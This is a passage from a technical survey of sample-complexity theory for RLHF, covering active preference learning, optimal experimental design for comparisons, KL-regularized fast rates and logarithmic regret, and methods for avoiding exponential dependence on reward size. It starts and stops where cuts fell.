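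It remains to show that the uncertainties of the labelled comparisons cannot stay large. The proof replaces Hₜ with an unweighted matrix, Vₜ = 4I + Σ zₛzₛᵀ. Since every weight is at least 1/κ, Hₜ is at least Vₜ/κ in every direction if λ is at least 4/κ. Therefore

√(zₜᵀHₜ⁻¹zₜ) ≤ √κ · uₜ, where uₜ = √(zₜᵀVₜ⁻¹zₜ).

Feature vectors have norm at most 1, so zₜ has length at most 2 and uₜ is at most 1.

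The lemma follows from tracking the determinant of Vₜ, which grows as the ellipsoid of plausible parameters shrinks. A standard identity gives

det Vₜ₊₁ = (1 + uₜ²) det Vₜ.

A label in a well-measured direction barely changes the determinant, while a label in an unmeasured direction can double it. But the determinant cannot keep doubling. It starts at 4^d. After T labels, the eigenvalues of the matrix add up to at most 4d + 4T, and their product is largest when they are all equal, so the determinant is at most (4 + 4T/d)^d. Dividing by the initial value and taking logarithms gives

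Σ ln(1 + uₜ²) ≤ d ln(1 + T/d).

For any u between 0 and 1, u² is at most 2 ln(1 + u²), so

Σ uₜ² ≤ 2d ln(1 + T/d).

With 100 features and 10,000 labels, the squared uncertainties add up to at most 923, an average of 0.092 per label. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the sum of the uncertainties themselves is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. The worst-context gap is then at most

ρ√κ · √(2d ln(1 + T/d)/T) = Õ(d√(κ/T)).

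Das and colleagues' lemma can fail because they don't require each uncertainty to be at most 1. For example, with two features, S = 1, and their choice of λ, the first squared uncertainty can be about 27, but their formula gives an upper bound of 10.7. Setting λ = 4/κ, as above, fixes the proof and increases ρ by at most a constant factor.

### Where √κ enters

The factor √κ comes only from replacing Hₜ with Vₜ, which treats every labelled comparison as if it were as lopsided as the reward bound allows. Earlier bounds contain the full factor κ because they measure the estimation error with the unweighted matrix from the start.

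The difference is easiest to see for one pair with n labels. The learner estimates the win probability p and converts it into a reward difference. Dividing by the slope σ' magnifies any error in p by up to κ. The earlier analyses combine this magnification with the noise of a fair coin, which gives an error of order κ/√n. But the variance of a label is p(1 − p), which under the Bradley-Terry model is exactly σ'. Labels on lopsided pairs are therefore less noisy as well as less sensitive. The standard error of p is √(σ'/n), and dividing by the slope gives

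1/√(nσ') ≤ √(κ/n).

For the general case, Das and colleagues must also show that the slopes at the estimate θ̂ₜ are not too different from those at θ*. They use the fact that the absolute value of the slope of σ' never exceeds σ', which keeps σ' from changing abruptly. This step contributes to the factor S^(3/2) in ρ.

With S = 5 and 100 features, a bound of d√(κ/T) falls below 10, the largest possible loss, after about 2.2 million comparisons. A bound of κd/√T requires 49 billion. Including the factor S^(3/2), which is about 11, raises the 2.2 million to about 275 million. Later papers examine whether even the √κ factor is necessary.

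### The odd prompt again

APO's guarantee is too loose to be useful in the example that Das and colleagues use against random prompts. None of the calculations under this heading are in their paper. In that example, θ* has length 2 ln(N − 1) and all difference vectors have length 1, so κ is about N². With 10,000 prompts, κ is about 100 million. Ignoring constants, logarithms and S^(3/2), the bound is 2N/√T, or 2,000 at T = 100, although no policy can lose more than 9.2 in this example. The bound doesn't fall below 9.2 until about 4.7 million comparisons. By then, a learner drawing prompts at random would have collected about 470 labels for the odd prompt.

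APO itself needs only a few labels. In the first round, all prompts are equally uncertain. If APO labels a common prompt first, the common direction becomes a little less uncertain, however small the label's weight. The odd prompt's difference vector points partly in a direction that APO has not measured, so the odd prompt is now the most uncertain, and APO labels it in the second round. If APO starts with the odd prompt, it labels a common one second.

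If the better response wins both comparisons, the third estimate is exactly θ*. But APO returns the average of its estimates, which also includes θ̂₁ = 0 and θ̂₂. On the odd prompt, θ̂₂ scores the worse response higher by the same margin that θ̂₃ scores the better one higher, so the two cancel at T = 3, and the next estimate breaks the tie. With four labels, APO picks the better response to every prompt with probability 0.9997. If it returned its latest estimate instead of the average, two labels would be enough.

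The theorem can show an advantage over random prompts when rewards stay moderate. Suppose θ* has length 3, which makes κ about 22, and there are 10 million prompts and 100,000 comparisons. A learner that draws prompts at random misses the one odd prompt 99% of the time, and its expected gap is about 1 for one of the two parameters described earlier. APO's bound is about 0.15, including the factor S^(3/2) but not the other constants and logarithms, and it doesn't depend on how many common prompts the pool contains.

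### Do the choices need the labels?

An active learner chooses what to label, and it is also adaptive if earlier labels influence its choices. APO is adaptive in a limited way, because labels affect its choices only through the weights in Hₜ.

For large experiments, Das and colleagues use a version with the unweighted matrix, which takes less computation and memory. This version is active but not adaptive. Its matrix depends only on which comparisons the learner has selected, so the learner could list every comparison before collecting any labels. As they note in the earlier version of their paper, the change does not affect the theoretical result. In the proof, the selection rule applies to Vₜ instead of Hₜ. The unweighted version also does not need averaging. The largest uncertainty under Vₜ can never rise from one round to the next, so the bound holds for the last estimate too.

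If the list can be fixed in advance, the learner can look for the best one. Statisticians study this problem as optimal design. A design π gives each available comparison a share π(z) of the labels. Let

V(π) = Σ π(z) zzᵀ and g(π) = max over z of zᵀV(π)⁻¹z.

After T labels in these proportions, the largest squared uncertainty of any comparison is g(π)/T. A G-optimal design minimizes g(π). The minimum is d if the difference vectors span all d dimensions, by a 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz.

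The proof takes only a few lines. If we average zᵀV(π)⁻¹z over the comparisons in proportion to their shares, we get the trace of V(π)⁻¹V(π), which is d. The maximum cannot be below the average, so no design has g(π) < d. Now take the design with the largest determinant of V(π), which statisticians call D-optimal. Moving a small share of its labels to some comparison z changes the logarithm of the determinant at the rate

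zᵀV(π)⁻¹z − d.

No move can increase the determinant, so this rate is never positive, and zᵀV(π)⁻¹z is at most d for every z. The D-optimal design is therefore also G-optimal.

In the example with the odd prompt, the best design gives half the labels to the odd prompt and half to a common one, and the squared uncertainty of each is 2/T. With d features, a design never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different comparisons, or 5,050 for 100 features, even if the pool contains millions.

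The Frank-Wolfe algorithm can find a nearly optimal design. It repeatedly finds the comparison with the largest zᵀV(π)⁻¹z and shifts some of the labels to it. APO without weights does almost the same thing, adding one label at a time to the most uncertain comparison.

### Optimal designs for preference data

Scheid and colleagues turned this into an RLHF procedure called ODPO. It computes the features of all prompts and responses, uses Frank-Wolfe to choose the comparisons, sends them to labellers all at once, fits θ once and returns the greedy policy. APO and APPO wait for each label before choosing the next comparison, which Scheid and colleagues consider unrealistic.

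Their worst-context gap is Õ(d/√T). It contains no κ because they assume S = 1, so rewards differ by at most 2 and the slope of σ is at least 0.1. This number still enters the constant. For larger S, the same proof would give κd/√T, but the extra √κ comes from the analysis and not from fixing the comparisons in advance. The radius ρ in the proof for APO is valid for any list of comparisons, so combining it with an optimal design gives d√(κ/T). (Neither paper does this.)

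The upper and lower bounds have the same order, but their constants are far apart. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the bounds put the expected gap between 0.0017 and about 75, while the largest possible gap is 2. The upper bound falls below 2 only after about 33 million comparisons.

The theorem also requires T ≥ d², partly because each comparison must get a whole number of labels. A design might give a comparison 0.3 labels, and rounding every such share up to 1 can add up to one label per comparison in the design. Scheid and colleagues say typical datasets have between 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons. With 100,000, the condition allows at most 316 features.

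They also show why the learner must be able to choose its contexts. Suppose prompts arrive one at a time, and the learner chooses only which two responses to compare. On the first T − 1 prompts, the responses differ only in the first feature. On the last prompt, they differ only in the second, and the two responses are 2 units of reward apart. The learner gets one label about the second feature, and that label is wrong about 12% of the time. Its expected worst-context gap is therefore at least about 0.24 for one of the two possible signs of the second weight, however large T is. The bounds for MaxInP and CoLSTIM avoid this problem by assuming random contexts or by measuring regret, which counts such a prompt only once.

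*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem to rankings of K responses. Ranking four responses to a prompt gives information about six difference vectors at once, so the design has to give shares to whole lists instead of pairs. A list's value is now the sum of zᵀV(π)⁻¹z over its pairs. The paper proves that the smallest possible worst-case value is still d, and that d(d + 1)/2 lists are still enough.

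Their method, Dope, labels lists in these proportions. Its largest squared error is of order K⁶d²/T, also under the assumption S = 1. K⁶ is 64 for pairs and 15,625 for rankings of five, but they note that the bound they build on may be loose in K. They also bound the expected number of pairs that Dope puts in the wrong order by

Σ exp(−Δ²T/(C'K⁴d) + d),

where the sum runs over all pairs in all lists, Δ is the reward difference of each pair and C' is a constant. For comparisons of two responses, a term becomes small only once T exceeds the order of d²/Δ². Beyond that point it falls exponentially, just as the chance of an error does for a single pair with a fixed difference.

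Choosing which comparisons to ask about is computationally harder when people compare trajectories. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls REGIME's search for the two most uncertain policies intractable. Its own algorithm combines randomised exploration with optimal design, and needs Õ(κd³/ε²) iterations to reach a gap of ε. This corresponds to a gap of order d√(κd/T), with √κ as in APO but an extra √d. The new bound is smaller than REGIME's κ²d²/ε² labels when κ is larger than d. With 10 features and κ = 405, it is about 40 times smaller.

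A design can also be restricted to choosing prompts and a distribution over responses for each prompt. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* constructs such a design whose largest variance is guaranteed to be at most d², compared with the d that Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem gives when comparisons can be chosen freely. With d = 100 features, the guaranteed margin of error can therefore be up to ten times as large.

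### When the factor is √d instead of d

The factor d in these bounds is the product of two factors of √d. The uncertainty of the worst-measured comparison contributes √(d/T). The radius ρ contributes the other √d, because it allows the estimation error θ̂ − θ* to point in whichever direction causes the largest error in a given comparison.

If the learner fixes all its comparisons in advance, the second √d may be unnecessary. With enough labels, the error zᵀ(θ̂ − θ*) for any one comparison z is then close to a sum of independent noise terms, and its standard error is at most √(κd/T). Errors many times the standard error are rare, so the largest error among L comparisons is usually at most about √(2 ln L) standard errors, or 5.3 for a million comparisons. Replacing √d with √(ln L) gives the gap of order √(κd ln L/T) that follows from *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Mukherjee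 and colleagues make the same distinction for people who give each response a numerical score. The squared error is of order d²/T with infinitely many feature vectors and, up to a logarithmic factor, d/T with finitely many.

The smaller factor requires a limited number of possible responses. Suppose a policy can answer a prompt with any sequence of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of response pairs for this prompt is finite, but its natural logarithm is about 2,160. With 100 features, d is the better factor.

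The argument also requires that the learner not use the labels to choose its comparisons. If an early label affects which comparisons follow, its noise is no longer independent of their difference vectors, and the standard error for a fixed list does not apply. Saha's second algorithm for duelling bandits avoids this by sorting comparisons into stages, so that the choices within a stage do not depend on the labels collected in it. APO has no such stages, so for a pool of a million pairs and 100 features, a learner that ignores the labels until it has collected them all has a better guarantee than APO.

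### What adaptive choices could still gain

A fixed design already reaches the lower bound of order d/√T, apart from κ and logarithmic factors. On particular problems, however, the learner can use the labels it has to decide where further labels would be most useful.

One use is the weights in APO's matrix. In the example with reward differences of 0 and 4, a learner that splits its labels equally estimates the difference of 4 much less precisely than the difference of 0. Using the weights shifts labels to the second comparison and reduces the larger standard error by about 27%. The extra labels help establish whether the difference is 4 or 3.5, which matters only if another prompt trades off the two features.

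Mukherjee and colleagues examined a more adaptive version of their design but concluded that it would be harder to implement and analyse, and in their experiments it had no benefit for comparisons of two responses. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) takes the weights into account without waiting for labels. It studies policies trained with a penalty for departing from a reference policy and shows that the upper and lower bounds on their gap both depend on a single quantity, the trace of a matrix product. This quantity sums the uncertainty over all directions, giving more weight to those in which an error does more harm. The best design depends on the unknown θ*, so the paper substitutes the parameter of the reference policy, which the learner knows beforehand. This is a reasonable guess because the penalty keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy, and the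 paper proves a guarantee for the resulting design.

Labels can also show which responses are bad, but APO never uses them this way, so it may use some of them to measure differences between responses that no sensible policy would choose. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that combining optimal designs with elimination produces adaptive algorithms. The learner collects one batch of labels, discards clearly inferior responses and computes a new design for the rest. If the remaining responses differ in only 10 of 100 dimensions, the best value of g falls from 100 to 10, and the learner needs a tenth as many labels to measure them equally well. Das and colleagues discard inferior actions in their version of APO that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. Discarding does not help in their lower-bound example, where every wrong sign lowers the reward so little that the learner cannot confidently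 rule out many actions.

Scheid and colleagues also suggest batches as a practical compromise between fixing the whole list in advance and waiting for each label before choosing the next comparison. But a batch can waste labels if the learner doesn't update the matrix while filling it. The practical version of APO ranks all comparisons by uncertainty at the start of a batch and takes the top ones, without updating the matrix in between. Suppose it does this for the pool with one odd prompt, in batches of ten, and the first batch contains only common prompts. Every later batch then includes the odd prompt once and nine common prompts that all measure the same direction. Out of 100 labels, 9 go to the odd prompt. If APO updated the matrix after each selection, about half would. This update requires extra computation but no labels.

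### How much choosing can save

For a fixed list of comparisons with design π and enough labels, the argument for APO gives a worst-context gap of order

√(κ d g(π)/T),

apart from logarithms and powers of S. This bound makes it possible to compare ways of choosing prompts. All of them have a rate of 1/√T, and the number of labels needed for a given guarantee is proportional to g(π). An optimal design has g(π) = d. Drawing prompts at random from the pool with one odd prompt in 10,000 has g(π) = 10,000, so it takes 5,000 times as many labels as the optimal design, for which g(π) is 2.

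Mukherjee and colleagues give a similar example with L questions and people who score the answers. Uniform sampling has a squared error of order dL/T in this example, compared with d²/T for their design. They also note that uniform sampling is known to be competitive on real problems where the features cover the space fairly evenly, so that g(π) is already close to d.

Developers can calculate g(π) for random prompts before they pay for labels, because it depends only on the features of the prompts and responses in their pool. If g(π) is 150 for a model with 100 features, an optimal design can reduce the number of labels in the bound by at most a third. If it is 100,000, an optimal design needs a thousandth as many. The calculation is reliable only if the features capture the differences that matter. If they do not record whether a response warns about dangerous drug combinations, the odd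 prompt looks like all the others, and neither APO nor an optimal design will favor it.

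## 2024 to 2026: faster rates when the policy must stay near a reference model

Choosing comparisons well lowers only the constant in front of 1/√T, but a different objective can change the rate itself. RLHF usually already penalises a policy for departing from the reference policy, its starting model. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved that the gap eventually shrinks as 1/T if the measure of success also includes this penalty.

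### Reward minus a penalty

Under this objective, a policy π draws its response at random and gives response a to prompt x with probability π(a|x). Its value is

J(π) = average reward of π − (1/η) KL(π, π_ref).

KL(π, π_ref) is the KL divergence, here the average of ln[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] over contexts and over the responses that π draws. If the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time and π always gives the same one, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. The penalty is the divergence divided by η, so a smaller η means a stronger penalty. For this π, the penalty is 0.069 units of reward if η = 10 and 0.69 if η = 1.

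The policy with the highest value is

π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) e^(η r(x,a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with two responses and η = 10, π* gives the better one 73% of the time if it leads by 0.1 and 99.3% of the time if it leads by 0.5. A greedy policy would always give the better one, however small its lead.

Solving this formula for r and substituting the result into J shows that the value of any policy π is the average of (1/η) ln Z(x) minus (1/η) KL(π, π*). The regularised gap, which is the value of π* minus the value of π, is therefore

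J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η) KL(π, π*).

This is an average over contexts, not a worst-context gap.

### Why the error enters squared

The learner has an estimate r̂ of the reward, with error Δ = r̂ − r, and uses the policy π̂ that would be best if r̂ were correct. To see what the error costs, introduce it gradually. Let π_γ be the best policy for the reward r + γΔ, so that γ = 0 gives π* and γ = 1 gives π̂. Write E_γ and Var_γ for the mean and variance over responses drawn from π_γ. In a single context,

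KL(π_γ, π*) = γη E_γ[Δ] − ln E_0[e^(γηΔ)].

As γ increases, the logarithm grows at the rate ηE_γ[Δ], which cancels the growth that comes from the factor γ in the first term. Only the change in E_γ[Δ] itself is left. That mean grows at the rate ηVar_γ(Δ), so the divergence grows at the rate γη²Var_γ(Δ). Adding this up from γ = 0 to γ = 1 and dividing by η gives

regularised gap = η ∫₀¹ γ Var_γ(Δ) dγ ≈ (η/2) Var(Δ).

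The approximation is good when ηΔ is small, because the policies π_γ are then nearly identical. Zhao and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound, η times the average squared error under one of the policies between π* and π̂. (Their main text states an intermediate step without a factor γ that the appendix includes, but the bound holds either way.)

Suppose η = 10 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 across the responses to a prompt. The gap is about 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. Four times as many labels halve the error, which cuts the gap to a quarter, 5 × 0.0025 = 0.0125. An exact calculation for two equally good responses shows how rough the approximation is. If the estimate is 0.1 too high for one and 0.1 too low for the other, the policy gives the first 88% of the time and the gap is 0.033. With errors of 0.05, the gap is 0.011. Because the responses are equally good, the policy loses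 no reward, and the whole gap is the penalty for moving needlessly away from the reference model.

A greedy policy with errors of 0.1 can pick a response that is worse by up to 0.2, and halving the errors only halves this loss. It switches from one response to the other as soon as their estimated order changes. The regularised policy instead shifts its probabilities slightly, which lowers J very little near its maximum. The variance is also unaffected by any error that is the same for all responses to a prompt, and this is the part of the reward that cannot be estimated from comparisons.

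The rate follows from how precisely T labels determine the reward. If the learner draws both responses of each pair from a policy close to π* and their rewards are close, the maximum-likelihood estimate has an average squared error of about 4d/T in the reward difference of a pair. That is twice the variance of Δ, so

regularised gap ≈ ηd/T.

With 100 features and η = 10, the gap is about 0.1 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.01 after 100,000. If the gap shrank at a rate of 1/√T, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 would mean going from 10,000 comparisons to 1 million. These figures are not from the papers, whose bounds have larger constants.

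### Sampling in two stages

The calculation assumes that the labelled pairs come from a policy close to π*, which the learner does not know at the start. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 method therefore collects labels in two stages. The learner first draws m prompts at random, samples two responses to each from the reference policy, and collects the labels. It fits a reward to these comparisons and computes the best policy for that reward. For n further prompts, it samples both responses from this intermediate policy and collects labels again. It then refits the reward to all m + n comparisons and returns the best policy for the new estimate.

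To reach a regularised gap of order ε, the method needs m of order η²D² ln N and n of order (η/ε) ln N, for a total of order

max(η²D², η/ε) · ln N.

Here N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate all the candidates. Both counts also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. Researchers have tried to remove this factor in other work from 2024 onwards.

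D measures how well the reference policy covers the possible responses. Adding a separate constant to a reward function for each prompt doesn't affect any comparison. If two candidate reward functions, after one is shifted this way, typically differ by 0.1 on the reference policy's own responses, they differ by at most 0.1D on any response. For a linear reward, the same optimal design that spreads comparisons evenly gives a reference policy with D² of order d, but the model that a developer starts with may have a much larger D.

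The first stage makes the reward errors smaller than 1/η on every response. The probability that the intermediate policy gives each response is then within a constant factor of its probability under π*, so the intermediate policy's responses are the right ones to label in the second stage. Because the first stage has a fixed length, poor coverage adds to the number of labels instead of multiplying it. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with earlier analyses, which also included the penalty but bounded the gap by the error itself instead of its square. Those analyses required C²/ε² labels, where C is the largest factor by which any policy can raise a response's probability above its reference probability.

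With η = 10, D² = 100 and ε = 0.001, each stage takes about 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and ln N. The older bound would require at least a million. But in the pool with one odd prompt in 10,000, D² is 10,000 if the reference policy gives both responses equally often. The first stage alone then takes about a million comparisons, and the fast rate matters only for gaps below 1/(ηD²), or 0.00001.

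In simulations with five actions and a uniform reference policy, splitting the comparisons equally between the stages produced a much smaller gap than drawing all of them from the reference policy.

### A lower bound with two regimes

The same paper shows that the rate of 1/T cannot hold for every η. In its hard problem, M prompts are equally common and each has two responses that the reference policy gives equally often. One response is better by c, and the learner does not know which. Each prompt receives about T/M labels, so if c is √(M/T), the learner cannot reliably tell the responses apart. A learner with no information about a prompt does best to keep the even split, which costs

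(1/η) ln cosh(ηc/2).

When ηc is small, the shortfall is about ηc²/8, or ηM/(8T). When ηc is large, it is about c/2, or √(M/T)/2. With M = 100 and η = 10, increasing T from 10,000 to 40,000 comparisons cuts the shortfall to about a quarter, from 0.012 to 0.003. With η = 1,000, the same increase only cuts it by about half, from 0.049 to 0.024.

In general, the number of labels needed for a gap of ε is at least of order

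min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · ln N.

The two expressions are equal at ε = 1/η. Below that, the lower bound is η/ε, the same order as the upper bound once ε is also small enough for the second stage to dominate. (The problem has 2^M possible reward functions, so M is of order ln N. The last line of the published proof gives N as M.)

### Coverage of the best policy alone

The two-stage method requires the reference policy to cover every response well enough to distinguish all candidate rewards. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) studies a fixed dataset drawn from the reference policy and weakens this to coverage of the best policy alone. Its pessimistic learner still needs only on the order of 1/ε samples. The paper also proves that for small ε every method needs at least the order of

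ηC* ln N/ε

samples, where C* is the largest ratio of π*(a|x) to π_ref(a|x). Coverage of the best policy is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the fast rate.

The penalty limits how bad this coverage can be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for π* implies that C* is at most e^η, which is 7.4 for η = 2 and about 22,000 for η = 10. Without a penalty, the best policy might always give a response that the reference policy gives once in a trillion times.

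*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) uses the same condition for a finite set of actions. This condition typically gives a much smaller coefficient than requiring the data to cover all policies. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains a rate of 1/ε for the reversed penalty KL(π_ref, π), which is largest when a policy almost never gives responses that the reference policy gives often.

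*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* takes the bounded ratio further and drops pessimism. Every policy that is best for some reward between 0 and 1 gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. Data from the reference policy therefore covers all the policies the learner might choose, and the learner can use its estimate directly. ("Greedy" here means using the estimate without a correction. The resulting policy is still random.) For comparisons drawn from the reference policy, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ once

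T ≥ 6η e^(2η+1) ln(N/δ)/ε.

With 1,000 candidate rewards, 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, this is about 120,000 comparisons for η = 1 and 1.8 billion for η = 5. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the strong penalty at η = 1 keeps the best policy close to the reference policy, which has a regularised gap of at most 0.125 before any training.

### Logarithmic regret

When a learner collects comparisons over T rounds, gaps of order 1/t sum to only about ln T, compared with about 2√T for gaps of order 1/√t. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved the first logarithmic regret bound that needs no coverage assumption, where regret is the sum of the regularised gaps.

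Their algorithm, KL-UCB, adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimated reward and samples from the best policy for the adjusted rewards. If each adjusted estimate is at least as high as the true reward, the gap is at most η times the average squared error under the policy the learner is using, so the learner can measure the relevant error from its own data. For linear rewards, the elliptic potential lemma bounds the sum of squared uncertainties directly, so the proof doesn't need the step that introduced √T in the proof for APO.

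The regret of KL-UCB is of order ηd_E ln(NT). The eluder dimension d_E measures how often a model that fits the old data well can still be wrong about new data, and for linear rewards it is about d, up to logarithmic factors. Zhao and colleagues prove this bound for a learner that observes numerical rewards, and remark without proof that their results extend to comparisons. For the greedy method, the extension has been proved with Bradley-Terry labels. In each round, this method compares a response from its current policy with one from the reference policy, and its regret is logarithmic in T but exponential in η. In simulations with η = 1, its regret grew at about the same rate as that of methods with a bonus and ended slightly higher. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) finds logarithmic regret from comparisons for a wider family of penalties, again because the gap depends on the squared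 error.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension from the greedy bound. Any two policies that are best for rewards between 0 and 1 have probabilities within a factor of e^(2η) of each other. Data from every earlier round therefore measures the current policy's errors, and the average squared error after t rounds is at most of order e^(2η) ln(NT)/t. Summing over the rounds gives a regret of order

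η e^(2η) ln T · ln(NT).

For linear rewards with d features, ln N is about d times a logarithm, so the bound is still proportional to d, whereas the older bounds are proportional to d².

For Bradley-Terry labels, Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that uses a bonus and has regret of order min(ηd_E, √(d_E T)), ignoring logarithms and ln N. The greedy bound is smaller if e^(2η) ln T is below d_E. With T = 10,000, this requires η below about 1.2 when d_E = 100, and below 5.8 even when d_E is a million. In a simulation with numerical rewards, three contexts and three actions, the greedy learner had lower regret for small and moderate η, while KL-UCB had lower regret for large η. A large η means a weak penalty, so the greedy policy can concentrate on an action that only looks good and stop testing the others.

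*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) criticises the original greedy bound for growing without limit as η increases, even though the regret should return to the ordinary √T. Its own bound for comparisons is of order (ln T)² for small η, with no exponential factor, and becomes √T as η grows, but it assumes that the data covers the features well.

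### Where logarithmic regret ends

The sharpest account of the change from one rate to the other is for K actions with numerical rewards and a single context. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, show that a version of KL-UCB has regret of order

ηK(ln T)² if η ≤ √(T/K), and √(KT) if η is larger,

again leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. They prove lower bounds that nearly match in both cases. The general bound for KL-UCB gives K² where theirs has K.

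The lower bound for strong penalties required a new construction. In the standard one, the learner must find a single action whose reward is unusually high. A strong penalty keeps every good policy close to uniform, so that action has a probability of only about 1/K, and a mistake about it adds little to the shortfall. Ji and colleagues instead raise or lower the rewards of half the actions by a small amount, so the learner makes many mistakes at once and their contributions to the shortfall add up.

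A simulation used four actions and a million rounds, for which the threshold √(T/K) is 500. Without a penalty, the regret in the hardest problem grew as √T. With η between 5 and 500, growth slowed, more so for smaller η. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a similar change for tasks with H steps and a simulator the learner can query. The number of simulated steps needed is proportional to H³/ε² for large ε and to ηH³/ε once ε is below 1/η.

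### Why the d/√T limit still stands

These results are consistent with the lower bound of order d/√T, because that bound concerns the ordinary gap, the shortfall in reward alone. The hard problem used to prove the bound shows how much the ordinary and regularised gaps can differ. (The papers do not include the following calculation.) With 100 features, 10,000 comparisons and η = 10, a reference policy that chooses uniformly among the corners of the cube gets half of the signs wrong on average. Each wrong sign lowers the reward by 0.01, so this policy's ordinary gap is 0.5. Its regularised gap is only 0.0125, even before the learner collects any labels. The best regularised policy gets each sign right just 52.5% of the time, and its ordinary gap is 0.475, so a learner can come very close to that policy and still earn little of the available reward.

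A short argument connects the two gaps. Let π° be the policy with the highest average reward. Its value J(π°) cannot exceed J(π*), and since the penalty is never negative, the average reward of any policy π is at least J(π). Therefore

ordinary gap of π ≤ regularised gap of π + (1/η) KL(π°, π_ref).

If each prompt has a single best response, the divergence is the average of ln(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of giving that response. If p is 1/1,000 for every prompt, the divergence is 6.9, so with η = 10 the last term is 0.69. More labels reduce the regularised gap but not this term.

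Only a weaker penalty reduces it, and a weaker penalty makes reward errors more costly. Write L for the divergence and use the estimate ηd/T for the regularised gap. The sum

ηd/T + L/η

is smallest when η = √(LT/d), where both terms are equal and the sum is

2√(Ld/T).

The rate is 1/√T again. With 100 features and L = 6.9, the best η is about 26 at T = 10,000 and the sum is 0.53. At T = 40,000, the best η is about 53 and the sum is 0.26. In the cube problem, the reference policy gives the best action with probability 2^(−d), so L is d ln 2. The sum is then of order d/√T, the same order as the lower bound.

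Ji and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. Methods that are trained with a penalty but evaluated on reward alone still need on the order of 1/ε² samples. An algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may also have more ordinary regret than necessary.

Which rate applies to a language model depends on why its developers use the penalty. Zhao and colleagues (2025) give one reason, which is that training on a reward can damage abilities the model already has. If staying close to the reference model is valuable for that reason, the penalty belongs in the measure of success and the gap can fall as 1/T. If developers use the penalty only to protect against errors in the fitted reward, they should weaken it as labels accumulate, and the shortfall in reward then shrinks as 1/√T. Zhao and colleagues also point to language models that improved substantially with only tens of thousands of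 samples. This is consistent with a fast rate but doesn't establish one, because it doesn't show how the remaining gap changed with T.

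## 2024 to 2026: removing the exponential dependence on the size of rewards

Many bounds in earlier sections contain κ or its square root, and κ grows exponentially with the largest reward difference. In 2024 and 2025, two groups of researchers suggested that this exponential dependence might be unavoidable. Newer algorithms avoid it in some settings by making most of their comparisons between good actions.

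### What one label reveals

After n labels on a pair with reward difference Δ, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 1/√(nσ'(Δ)), as in the analysis of APO. Here σ'(Δ) is the Fisher information of one label.

| Reward difference | How often the worse action wins | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
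| 10 | 1 in 22,027 | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

The low information is a problem when the learner judges two good responses by comparing each with a bad one, as it was with AE-Borda's random opponents. Responses with rewards of 10 and 9 beat a response with a reward of 0 in 99.995% and 99.988% of comparisons, respectively, so the learner needs about 28,000 labels on each pair before the difference between these win rates equals one standard error. If it compares the two good responses directly, it needs only about four labels to distinguish them from a tie by the same margin.

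### Why the cost looked unavoidable

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) studied language models that collect new labels during training in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. They started from online DPO, which samples both responses of each pair from the current policy and fits the next policy directly to the labels. They prove that online DPO can fail if the reference policy rarely gives the best response. Their example has only two responses and a weak penalty (η above 11.5). With constant probability, every policy in the first ½e^(η/8) rounds has a regularised gap of at least 1/8. For η = 100, this lasts about 134,000 rounds.

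Their own algorithm, XPO, adds a bonus for policies that assign low probability to responses the reference policy has already produced. This pushes the policy towards responses it has not tried. In each round, XPO compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy.

The bonus removes the exponential dependence on η, but the guarantee still depends exponentially on R_max, the largest possible difference between two rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report this in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* and add that Xie and colleagues conjectured that the dependence on R_max might be unavoidable. With linear rewards, R_max is at most 2S, and κ is about e^(R_max).

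Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to comparing the policy's responses with those of the reference policy. As the policy improves, its responses win almost every comparison, so the labels no longer help identify which of its good responses is best. They argue that this is a weakness of such algorithms themselves and that a better proof would not remove it.

Das and colleagues conjecture that no method can avoid a smaller factor, the √κ in APO's worst-context gap of order d√(κ/T).

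### Replacing the opponent as the policy improves

Chen and colleagues introduced the SE-POPO algorithm in February 2025. It divides the labelling budget into about R_max stages. In each stage, a fixed policy called the sampler generates one response in every pair. The first sampler is the reference policy, and the policy learned in each stage becomes the sampler for the next.

Each round within a stage has three steps:

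1. The learner draws a prompt at random, one response from its current policy and one from the sampler.
2. It requests a label.
3. It refits its policy to the labels from this stage, adding a bonus to the log-likelihood.

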